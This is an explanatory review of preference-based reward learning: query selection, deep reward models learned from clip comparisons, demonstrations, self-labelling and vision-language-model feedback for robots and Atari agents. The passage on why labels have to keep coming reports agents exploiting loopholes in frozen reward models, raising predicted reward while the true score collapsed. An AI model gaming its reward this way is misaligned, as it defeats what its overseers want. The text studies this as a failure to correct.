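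*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares two criteria for choosing questions, information gain and volume removal, with simulated users on four tasks and real people on three, including one on a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 actively chosen questions, 15 from each criterion. Learning was faster with information gain, and users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

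It makes sense that the benefit came early. Whatever the criterion for choosing pairs, once the robot has nearly learned the weights, the only pairs whose answers it can't predict are almost equally good, and the person finds those hard to compare too. Bıyık and colleagues, who extended information gain to the nonlinear rewards of their mini-golf robot, also expected each answer to add less information as the robot learned.

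### Ten questions at a time

Finding a good query can take longer than answering it. When Bıyık and Sadigh composed queries one at a time in 2018, the average wait ranged from 79 seconds in a driving simulator to 189 seconds for a simulated swimmer. The program has to update its distribution over weights after each answer and then search for two new runs. Users of another system that composed its queries this way complained that it was slow.

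They solved this by choosing ten queries together and updating the distribution only after the person had answered all ten. Several people with similar preferences can also share a batch. However, the ten highest-scoring queries are often nearly identical. On the circle, they would all be lines through the middle of the remaining arc, and the first answer would make most of the others redundant.

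The program therefore has to balance how informative each query is against how different it is from the rest. It starts with 500,000 random pairs of runs and keeps the 200 with the highest individual scores. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of these, too many to check. Bıyık and Sadigh's best method in 2018 was *successive elimination*, which finds the two most similar queries, discards the less informative one and repeats until ten remain.

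Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, added a method based on a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For two queries with information gains q₁ and q₂, the score of the pair is proportional to

q₁² q₂² (1 − S²)

where S measures their similarity, from nearly 0 for very different queries to 1 for identical ones. Two equally informative queries with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, against 0.99 if their similarity is 0.1. For larger batches, the program adds one query at a time, always taking the one that raises the score of the whole set most.

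The tests used five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions for each and users who made no mistakes. The new method learned fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination did best on the fifth, a lunar lander. Finding a query took about 3 seconds, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for composing queries one at a time.

On the lunar lander and a ball-tossing task, composing queries one at a time did worse than choosing them in batches, even for the same number of answers, because the search often failed to find good pairs. Batches would normally be expected to need more queries, since the program can't use the first answer to choose the second question. The time comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batching, because the batch methods chose runs from a ready-made list while the other method had to generate its own. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that updating the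 distribution after every answer would be slow even with a list.

In one study, ten people each answered 150 queries per task. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, and 100 for tossing a ball into the person's preferred basket. Both tasks had four features, which left three unknown angles. If every answer were free of noise and halved the remaining possibilities, 30 answers would narrow each angle about a thousandfold, so these people needed far more answers than in the ideal case. The study didn't include random queries for comparison, so it doesn't show how many answers active selection saved. One participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the program learned that preference.

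### An accurate reward or a good policy

These studies don't all measure the same kind of success. Wilson and colleagues and Akrour and colleagues measured how well the robot performed the task. Sadigh's group usually measured *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the true and the estimated weights:

alignment = (w · ŵ) / (‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖)

An alignment of 1 means that the estimate points in exactly the right direction. In the circle example, ten random queries leave an arc of about 33 degrees, so an estimate in the middle of it is off by at most about 16 degrees and has an alignment of at least 0.96. Whether that is good enough depends on the choices the robot faces. If it can take only two routes, comparing them once shows which is better, even though that rules out only half the circle. If it has to trade speed against safety in many situations, an error of 16 degrees may matter.

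The two aims lead to different queries. For their 2024 tests, Biyik and colleagues generated all the candidate runs from random actions, and they point out that comparing only bad runs can reveal the true weights as long as the runs cover the features well. APRIL only has to find a run that the expert likes, so it moves towards better and better runs and would learn little about how the expert ranks two bad ones.

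Learning an accurate reward is more useful if the robot will have to plan in new situations, provided that the features capture everything that matters. A single fixed task does not need most of that accuracy. In both cases, good pairs of behaviours to compare are hard to generate. *CRED*, which uses information gain, describes finding high-scoring pairs as a major challenge, and addresses it partly by designing the environments in which the robot acts.

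### Asking about what the teacher overlooked

All of these criteria depend on the probabilities the program currently assigns to possible reward functions, so they work badly when it assigns high probability to the wrong ones. This can happen when learning starts from a person's demonstration. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright and away from a laptop but pay no attention to how close it comes to people. The program may then infer that distance from people doesn't matter, and it has to use its first few queries to correct that mistake.

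Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the beliefs before asking anything. Earlier work had provided a way to detect from the demonstrations which features the person taught poorly, and a language model judges which features are irrelevant to the task. The program then treats the features in three ways:

- It keeps what it learned about well-taught features.
- It discards what it learned about poorly taught features, so that any weight is possible.
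- It assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero.

Information gain then automatically favours pairs that differ in the poorly taught features, since most of the remaining uncertainty is there.

In simulations of two tasks with a robot arm, correcting the program's beliefs before it chose its queries raised the reward of the runs it ranked highest by an average of 13.0 per cent after five queries and 11.3 per cent after ten. These gains were measured against a program that also chose its queries by information gain but kept its original beliefs. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four queries in a setting with two poorly taught features. The method also did better than one that deliberately asked about the poorly taught features without correcting the beliefs first.

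The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations improved the learned reward, and people found the questions easier with an explanation. But the researchers gave the program the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study didn't test what happens when the program identifies them incorrectly. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then fell, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others.

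*UBP2* pursues the other aim, a good policy, and extends the logic of APRIL to the robot's own practice. The robot imagines possible futures with its learned models and picks the actions that maximise

predicted reward + λᵣ × reward uncertainty + λ_d × transition uncertainty

added up over the steps it plans ahead, plus a similar term for the value of what follows. The λs set how much the robot favours uncertain behaviour, and the program tunes them during training. When it is time to ask for a comparison, the program ranks pairs from all its stored runs and prefers those that look both good and uncertain.

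On ten simulated manipulation tasks with a simulated teacher, the success rate averaged over training was 76.1 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent for the same method without any preference for uncertainty. Removing only the query selection rule lowered it to 69.3 per cent, so about half of the improvement depended on which pairs the teacher saw. On difficult tasks, the rule also did better than choosing the pairs with the most uncertain answers or those on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. On a door-opening task, choosing the most uncertain answers led to an average success rate of 0.1 per cent. Ensemble disagreement is a common criterion for deep networks, but it has failed to beat random queries on some tasks.

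## Learning without hand-coded features: deep networks and short clips

Query selection by information gain or volume removal works well when an engineer has already reduced the task to a handful of features, but nobody has such a list for a backflip. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the reward from everything the simulator measures. Fitting a network takes many more human answers than fitting a short list of weights, so they showed people clips of one to two seconds, which are quick to judge. They also trained the policy and the reward model at the same time, so that people could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

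### A network in place of features

In the control tasks, the reward network receives the robot's state, such as its joint angles and velocities, and the torques applied to its joints. It passes them through two layers of 64 units and outputs the predicted reward for that step. For the hopper, with 11 state values and 3 torques, the network has about 5,200 adjustable weights. For Atari games, the network receives images of the screen.

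The standard control tasks didn't need this much flexibility. Christiano and colleagues point out that the true rewards are at most quadratic functions of the network's inputs, so a simpler model could have learned them. The backflip formula that OpenAI published is more complicated, since one of its terms multiplies three measured quantities.

However, a network with 5,200 weights can memorise 700 answers without learning anything that applies to new clips. Several parts of the algorithm exist to prevent this.

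### Three processes at once

The robot practises, the person compares clips, and the reward model is updated, all at the same time. The robot trains on the latest version of the model, so the reward keeps changing while the robot is trying to maximise it. For the control tasks, the researchers used trust region policy optimisation, which learns from the robot's latest runs and limits how much each update can change the policy. They also added a small bonus for varied actions, because a robot that has settled into one habit will be slow to respond when the reward changes.

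The program trains three reward networks and averages their predictions. With 700 labels, each network trains on 700 random draws from them, with repeats allowed, which leaves out about 37 per cent of the labels. The program uses the left-out labels to test for memorising. If a network predicts them much worse than the labels it trained on, the program increases a penalty on large weights. It adjusts the penalty to keep the loss on the left-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

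Comparisons don't determine a reward's zero point or scale, so one network's rewards might run from −1 to 1 and another's from −100 to 100. The second network would almost entirely determine a plain average. The program therefore normalises each network's rewards to the same mean and spread before averaging them.

**Queries picked by disagreement.** The program draws ten times as many random pairs of clips as it will show the person. Each of the three networks predicts which clip the person will prefer, and the program keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the networks give the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred, the variance is 0.11. If all three give it a 50 per cent chance, the variance is zero, even though each prediction is as uncertain as possible. Like information gain, this rule avoids pairs for which every plausible reward function gives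 each clip an even chance. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as APRIL does.

**Fewer labels as training proceeds.** In the control tasks, a quarter of the labels compare clips from an untrained policy. After that, the rate of labelling is proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of steps so far. The rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. This gives the reward model a reasonable start and saves some labels for states that the robot reaches only once it has improved.

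### Eight tasks with the reward hidden

To measure how well this worked, the researchers took eight simulated tasks with known rewards and hid the rewards from the robot. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm answered most of the queries, with short instructions for each task:

| Task | What to prefer | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Centre moves right; height breaks ties | Contractors |
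| Walker (two legs) | Centre moves right; height breaks ties | Contractors |
| Swimmer | Centre moves right as fast as possible | Contractors |
| Cheetah | Moves right as fast as possible | One of the researchers |
| Ant (four legs) | Standing upright; speed to the right breaks ties | Contractors |
| Reacher (an arm) | Tip stays close to a target | One of the researchers |
| Pendulum | Points roughly upwards | Contractors |
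| Double pendulum | Both parts point upwards, with the cart near the centre | Contractors |

The researchers also altered the tasks. A hopper's run normally ends when it falls, which reveals something about the goal. They removed such endings and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward. This made the test stricter, because the robot had to learn from the labels that falling was bad. They also removed the penalty for large torques because people can't see torques in a video, and this made the test easier.

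With 700 human labels, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. Each label compared two 1.5-second clips, so the clips added up to only 35 minutes. Training on the learned reward was less stable, though, and its results varied more than those from the true reward.

The researchers also tried 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward itself. This is odd, because the teacher's answers contained no information beyond the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the robot is rewarded sooner for making progress. That would fit how the model learns, since each answer applies to a whole clip, including the steps before the high-reward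 part. Knox and colleagues' explanation for the success of the summed-reward model doesn't apply here, because it depends on people judging by regret, and this teacher judged by summed reward.

Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. These figures are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five, and the learned rewards gave variable results. On the hopper, one contractor also didn't follow the planned labelling schedule, which made progress irregular. All the experiments took place in a simulator, where repeated falls don't damage the robot.

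### When people beat the simulated teacher

On the Ant task, human labels did significantly better than simulated ones. The contractors had instructions to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The contractors' rule presumably helped because an ant has to stand before it can learn to walk, and their answers put standing first.

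Whoever wrote the instructions deserves at least part of the credit for this. A simulated teacher following the same rule might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

Something similar happened in Enduro, one of seven Atari games that the researchers tried with 5,500 human labels each. The player has to overtake other cars, which a program acting at random rarely manages. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the program ended up better than one trained on the game's own score. Programs trained on simulated labels did nearly as well as those trained on the game's score in BeamRider and Pong, but never matched them in Space Invaders or Breakout. On most games, human labels worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. With human labels, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game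 are confusing.

Hints of this kind can also do harm. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined the same kind of comparisons with recordings of an expert player. Human labels beat simulated ones on only one of nine games, and were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The annotators had favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and some agents then got stuck repeating those moves. Rewarding the Ant robot for standing upright doesn't cause this problem, because standing upright is useful throughout the task.

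### A backflip and a one-legged run

The standard tasks show that the method can recover a reward that somebody has already written. The researchers then used the same settings for behaviours that had no reward function:

- The hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 queries in less than an hour.
- The cheetah learned to run forward on one leg from 800 queries, also in less than an hour.
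- The Enduro player learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 queries. It managed this for a substantial part of the game but got confused when the background changed.

These behaviours had no true reward to measure them against, so the evidence for them is video. The researchers gave all the labels themselves. They knew how the algorithm used their answers and exactly what they wanted to see, so other people might well need more than an hour.

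People saw only a small part of what the robots did, around 0.1 per cent according to *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017). The share was probably nearer 1 per cent for the backflip, because the hopper practised for about 70 hours and the 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips contain 45 minutes of behaviour.

### Clips against single frames, comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time. They used simulated labels for these tests, 700 per control task and 5,500 per Atari game.

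On the control tasks, they replaced each clip with a single frame. The robots did much worse, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to catch up. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, found a smaller effect on a simulated cheetah that had to satisfy two simulated teachers with different priorities. With 300 queries per teacher, robots trained on clips of 1 or 35 steps improved faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps of practice. Those trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. A simulated teacher judges 50 steps as quickly as one, so this comparison leaves out the extra time a person would need to judge longer clips.

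In another test, the simulated teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of saying which clip was better. Comparisons worked much better on the control tasks, even though an exact score contains far more information, probably because the rewards vary so much in size. If clips are worth between 1 and 500 points and the program fits the scores by minimising the squared error, predicting 450 for a clip worth 500 adds 2,500 to the error. Swapping the scores of two clips worth 1 and 5 adds only 32, although an untrained robot has to learn from such small differences. With comparisons, the program is penalised for getting the order wrong whether the rewards are small or large.

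On Atari, the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed the problem of scale, and neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better. The teacher in these tests also gave perfect scores, whereas people's scores drift. The researchers had chosen comparisons mainly because people found them much easier to give consistently.

In two more tests of the ensemble, the program picked its queries at random. It kept all three networks in one test and used a single network in the other, which left no disagreement to measure. Comparing the two would show what averaging contributes, but Christiano and colleagues draw no conclusion about it. They do report that on some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random.

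### Does disagreement find better questions?

Later results were also mixed. Ibarz and colleagues returned to random queries for their Atari games because selecting queries by disagreement gave no improvement and slowed updates to the reward model. But in *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that selecting by disagreement clearly helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk, as did choosing the pairs whose answers a single model was least certain about. Both methods outperformed random queries even when the simulated teacher called more of the selected pairs a tie. On the cheetah, Adikari and colleagues selected the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates and saw only a modest gain.

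The results may be weak partly because three networks trained on overlapping labels are a very small sample of the reward functions that could be right. Their predictions may also differ most on strange clips that a good policy would never produce.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested whether a better rule for selecting queries would help. They trained reward networks on recorded behaviour from 12 simulated control datasets, with 60 queries each and five ways of estimating the network's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random queries with all five. For example, an ensemble of five networks learned clearly faster with queries chosen by information gain than with random ones. When queries were chosen by disagreement, the two most accurate methods did no better than with random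 queries.

These results measure how well the networks predicted a simulated teacher's answers. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods did better with chosen queries than with random ones. They suspect the annotators wanted different things, which none of the methods could represent. Random queries are therefore a reasonable default for a deep reward model with several annotators, and they don't require training extra networks to choose queries.

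### Why the labels have to keep coming

The clearest practical lesson came from a test in which the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning of training. The reward models learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour.

As the policy improves, the robot reaches states that nobody has judged, and the reward model's predictions are too low for some of them and too high for others. Training favours states with high predicted reward, so it steers the robot towards the overestimates. Without human feedback on these states, the errors go uncorrected.

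In Pong, labels given only at the start of training sometimes led to the endless rally described earlier. An untrained player often misses the ball and presumably scores rarely, so early clips show many lost points and few won ones. A reward model trained only on these clips can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that scoring is good. If people were still answering queries, they would soon compare a clip of a rally with one of a point being won, and a few such comparisons would teach the model that scoring is good.

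Collecting many labels doesn't solve the problem if labelling then stops. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs with up to 6,800 labels, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. The new agents did no better than the originals on any of the nine games, and much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the actual score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, these drops were only temporary, because annotators could mark down the new behaviour once it became common.

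The exact timing of the labels seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues used a simulated teacher to compare three schedules with the same total number of questions. All three asked questions throughout training, but one asked more early, one asked more late, and one spread them evenly. In most tasks, neither uneven schedule gave a big gain.

The 2026 cheetah experiment suggests that the range of behaviour people see matters, as well as when they see it. Adikari and colleagues kept asking questions during training, but took every clip from an initial phase when the robot practised reaching as many different states as possible. The cheetah still matched or slightly exceeded one trained on the teachers' true rewards, while a hopper reached 81 to 87 per cent of the true-reward result. In the 2017 test, the early clips came from an untrained robot, so they covered far fewer situations.

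## Reducing the number of human labels

In 2017, learning a backflip took 900 human labels, the standard control tasks took 700 each, and the Atari games took 5,500 each. Researchers have since reduced these numbers by using other sources of information, such as demonstrations, extra robot practice, stored runs, earlier tasks, or models trained on large collections of video. A low label count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what other information the method used.

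### Demonstrations as a head start

In some Atari games an untrained agent almost never scores, so people comparing clips of its play have no good reason to prefer one over another. Ibarz and colleagues first recorded an expert game tester playing and trained their agent to imitate the recordings. Annotators compared clips of the agent's play, and the agent then practised on the reward learned from those comparisons while the annotators continued to compare clips. The agent kept the expert's moves in its memory throughout and was penalised for rating any other move above them.

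The experiments used budgets from about 1,100 to 6,800 labels on nine games, mostly with a simulated teacher. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven games. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus 1,100 labels did better than 6,800 labels alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. Demonstrations helped little in most of the other games, and they made performance worse in Enduro because the expert played it poorly.

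Recording the demonstrations took little time compared with labeling. The BeamRider recordings contain 38,665 steps, or about 43 minutes of play, while 6,800 labels take six to nine hours at three to five seconds each. Demonstrations typically halved the total human time needed to reach the same performance. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single game, was enough for a significant improvement.

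Demonstrations can also supply labels directly. The program paired each early clip of the agent with a random clip of the expert and automatically labeled the expert's as better, which added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500 from humans. These extra labels improved results in the three games that are hardest to explore. They made results worse in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

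For robots with a linear reward, Palan and colleagues (2019) combined the two kinds of feedback in a method called DemPref. It treats a demonstration as evidence about the weights w before asking anything:

P(w) after the demonstration ∝ P(w) before × e^(β w · φ(demonstration))

Weights that give the demonstration a high score become more plausible, and β sets how strongly the demonstration shifts the distribution over weights. Each comparison then updates this distribution as usual. In simulation, DemPref needed fewer queries than active selection without demonstrations, and in a user study people preferred it to inverse reinforcement learning. As in Merker and colleagues' coffee example, the program may treat whatever the demonstrator ignored as unimportant.

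T-REX, by Brown and colleagues (2019), learns a reward without collecting new behaviour from the robot. A person ranks existing demonstrations from worst to best, and the program trains a network to assign higher total reward to higher-ranked demonstrations. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 ordered pairs, and the program can cut many pairs of shorter clips from each pair.

T-REX learns a reward that increases with the rank of the demonstrations, so the robot can continue the trend beyond the best one. A robot that imitated the demonstrations would end up only about as good as they are. If three hopper runs move at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second and the ranking follows speed, the learned reward will probably favour 2 metres per second as well. On Atari games and simulated robots, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. But the demonstrations came from partly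 trained agents, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores, so the rankings had no errors. The ranking also doesn't show where a trend stops being desirable. For example, a person who likes a faster hand-over from a robot arm doesn't want it to be as fast as possible.

### Practice before the first question

Many people can't demonstrate a task, and *PEBBLE* was designed for that case. It makes two changes to the 2017 method.

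*PEBBLE* makes the early queries more informative by letting the robot explore before a person compares any clips. An untrained robot mostly twitches on the floor, and comparing two clips of twitching provides very little information for training the reward model. During exploration, the robot receives a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, measured by the distance to a near neighbour among its stored states. The first clips the person sees therefore show a variety of movements.

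The second change lets the robot keep learning from old experience. The 2017 control experiments used an algorithm that learns from the latest runs and then discards them. *PEBBLE* uses soft actor-critic, which stores every step and trains on random samples of them. But each stored step keeps the reward that the reward model gave it at the time. If an early model rewarded lying still and the current one doesn't, the robot trains on contradictory rewards. So *PEBBLE* recalculates the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes.

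In simulated locomotion tasks, *PEBBLE* matched training on the true reward after 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher. A version of the 2017 method did not match its own result with the true reward after the same number of answers. Manipulation tasks such as opening a door or a drawer took thousands. Human teachers answered far fewer queries, with 200 for a four-legged robot to wave a front leg and 50 for a hopper to backflip. The backflip took 900 queries in 2017, but the evidence in each case is a video, and nobody scored the two flips against each other.

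*PEBBLE* needs fewer human labels because it uses more unsupervised practice and computation. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, name the computation needed for relabelling as its main limitation. For a physical robot, the exploration phase seems like the bigger problem, since rewarding the robot for reaching unfamiliar states also rewards it for new kinds of falls.

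Later methods still use no demonstrations or data from earlier tasks. *UBP2* also reports results for two of them, RUNE and MRN, on its ten manipulation tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm problems. RUNE rewards the robot for visiting states where its reward models disagree, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy's value estimates turn out. RUNE's average success rate was 60.8 per cent and MRN's was 61.6 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for *UBP2*. The version of *UBP2* that ignored uncertainty did hardly better than RUNE and MRN, so *UBP2*'s transition model doesn't explain the gap. These figures show faster learning for a given number of labels, which isn't quite the same as needing fewer labels.

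### Labels that the program gives itself

A robot's memory contains far more pairs of clips than people will ever compare. SURF, which Park and colleagues added to *PEBBLE* in 2022, trains the reward model on some of the unlabelled pairs. The model predicts which clip a person would prefer, and if its confidence is high enough, the program treats the prediction as a real label. SURF also gets several training examples from each human label by trimming the labelled clips at random, on the assumption that a person would have given the same answer for slightly shorter clips.

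A model can learn from its own confident predictions because they cover situations that the labelled clips don't. Training on them makes the model more consistent across similar behaviour, but if the predictions are wrong, it also reinforces the model's errors.

That danger is greatest with very few labels, which is also when people most want the method to work. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SURF with 10 labels per task. On one set of stored hopper runs, it scored 9.3, compared with 36.5 when the same 10 labels were used without guessed ones.

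Their own method bases the guesses on similarity between clips instead of on the reward model. A network that other researchers had trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking movements get similar lists. The program then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones by *optimal transport*, which matches two sets so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Each clip has a fixed total weight to distribute among its matches, so the unlabelled clips can't all be matched to a single labelled one.

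Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and the program wants a label for clips X and Y. Each clip has a weight of 0.5. If X matches A with weight 0.4 and B with 0.1, and Y does the reverse, the score for preferring X is

(0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.25 = 0.6

where 0.25 is the highest value the top line could take. A score of 1 would mean that X looks just like A and Y just like B, and a score of 0 means that the labelled pair has no bearing on the question. With more labelled pairs, the program adds up their contributions, and it keeps only guesses whose score is above a threshold.

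The results with 10 labels per task, averaged over four sets of stored locomotion runs and four Meta-World tasks, were:

| Reward learned from | Locomotion (score) | Manipulation (success) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labels | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| 10 labels and SURF's guesses | 59.5 | 51.0% |
| 10 labels and optimal-transport guesses | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| The true reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |

Without guesses, matching the true reward took roughly 50 to 100 labels for locomotion and about 1,000 for manipulation. These are the best current counts on the benchmarks, far below the thousands that manipulation once needed. However, most of the labels came from a simulated teacher. The robots also learned from a fixed store of runs without practising, and the locomotion runs came from agents that had trained on the true reward. The robots in *PEBBLE* had to find good behaviour for themselves, so its 1,400 labels aren't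 directly comparable with the 10 here.

Luu and colleagues also tested a physical Sawyer arm with a human teacher. With five labels, it learned to lift a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 without the guessed labels. With ten labels, it learned to open a drawer in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of differences this size. Someone had already controlled the arm by keyboard for 50 attempts at each task, about half of them successful. Marking each attempt as a success or a failure would have taken 50 quick judgements for each task and given about 625 ranked pairs, so it isn't clear that the number of comparisons needed reducing.

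### Reward models carried over from other tasks

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses the overlap between tasks to avoid training each reward model from scratch. For example, to open either a drawer or a window, the gripper should approach a handle, make contact and move it in a particular direction.

One method first trains a preference model on comparisons from earlier tasks. It uses *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights that a few updates can turn into a good model for any one of the tasks. Ordinary training would instead give a single model that does reasonably well on all of them. For a new task, the program collects a handful of comparisons, uses them to update the weights, and continues as usual.

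Pretraining the reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks reduced the feedback needed during training on new Meta-World tasks by a factor of 20, and the method also worked on a physical Franka Panda arm with human users. The factor counts only the new task's labels. A program can answer the comparisons for earlier tasks if their reward functions are known, but somebody had to write those functions. The saving therefore grows with the number of new tasks that reuse the same earlier ones. It also depends on the tasks being similar, because the numbers that describe a tabletop arm have different meanings from those that describe a four-legged robot.

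### Asking a vision-language model instead

RL-VLM-F (Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the person who compares examples with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Someone describes the task in a sentence, such as "fold the cloth diagonally". The model receives two images from different moments in the robot's practice, describes both, and then picks the one closer to the goal or reports no discernible difference. The program fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model to these answers.

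Researchers have since varied nearly every part of this method. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses Google's Gemini to compare stored clips and improves the policy directly from the answers. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses rankings of several runs, since full rankings make better statistical use of human judgements than separate pairs do.

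*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a vision-language model's answers match human judgements. The researchers reran RL-VLM-F with GPT-5 mini on videos from six robot set-ups, with 500 comparisons for each. They had already sorted the runs into failed, suboptimal and successful. When the two runs in a pair differed in quality, the model's choice matched that sorting 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

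If the errors are random, an answer that is right 55.5 per cent of the time carries less than 0.01 bits of information, so a program needs over a hundred of them to match one reliable answer. The test was somewhat harsh, because RL-VLM-F compares only the last frame of each run. If that frame shows a cup on a table, it doesn't show that the robot knocked the cup over on the way. GPT-5 mini is also a small model from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

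*PRIMT* (2025) compared model answers with labels from human experts and found that accuracy generally rose as the two clips became easier to tell apart by eye. People also find similar clips harder to compare, but vision-language models have trouble even with clips that differ mainly in timing. *PRIMT* therefore adds a language model that works from a text description of how each run unfolded.

Fixed rules can also replace human annotators. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used rule-based labels to train a robot to move through crowds. A clip without a collision is preferred to one with a collision. If neither or both have one, the clip that gets closer to the goal is preferred, and the label is adjusted slightly according to how often the robot came too near a pedestrian. This needs no human answers, but an engineer must still decide what matters and in what order. The method is closer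 to designing a reward by hand than to learning from people, although ranking two clips is easier than choosing exact weights for collisions and speed.

### One reward model for many robots

The newest approach trains a single reward model on recordings from many robots and uses it for tasks it was not trained on. The main obstacle is that public robot recordings are mostly of successes, but a reward model also has to recognise failure.

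*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created examples of failure from videos of successful robot runs. It kept the video and changed the instruction, so a video of a robot picking up an apple became an example of failing to pick up a pear. It also cut videos short to produce examples of half-finished attempts. The resulting models take a video of a whole run and score its progress from 1 to 5.

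The researchers then tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 runs with human-checked scores, and none did well on all tasks. Liang and colleagues report that the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a physical robot, training with RoboReward's scores produced a better policy than training with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, but rewards given by people still worked best.

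An average error of two-thirds of a point is large when the task is to decide which of two similar attempts was better. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that real pairwise choices often conflict with the order implied by separate scores. This is a long-standing argument for asking people to compare attempts rather than score them, and it now applies to machines too.

*Robometer* trains on comparisons as well as marks. Its data consist of about a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Nobody had to compare them by hand, because the program builds pairs whose answer it already knows:

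- A successful run beats a failed run of the same task.
- A run that follows the instruction beats a run of some other task.
- A video played forwards beats one in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot had undone its work.

The model also learns to predict progress at each frame of successful runs, where progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. The robot uses this prediction as its reward.

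Liang and colleagues measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, suboptimal and successful runs, on a scale from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect). Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64. The model also did better when it saw both videos together. Scoring each one separately and learning through the Bradley-Terry formula gave only 0.33.

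Given two runs of different quality, *Robometer* agreed with the researchers' sorting far more often than RL-VLM-F did:

| Robot | RL-VLM-F with GPT-5 mini | *Robometer* |
|---|---|---|
| Franka (first laboratory) | 52.1% | 75.0% |
| Franka (second laboratory) | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| xArm | 48.6% | 88.9% |
| Koch, two arms | 54.4% | 79.4% |
| Trossen, two arms | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| SO-101 | 56.7% | 90.0% |
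| Average | 55.5% | 82.5% |

An answer that is right 82.5 per cent of the time carries about a third of a bit, so three or four such answers carry about as much information as one perfect answer, provided the errors are random. They probably aren't, because a model that overlooks a loose grip will overlook it every time, and more answers won't correct that. The 82.5 per cent figure also measures agreement with quality grades rather than with people's choices between pairs, which would include disagreements among people.

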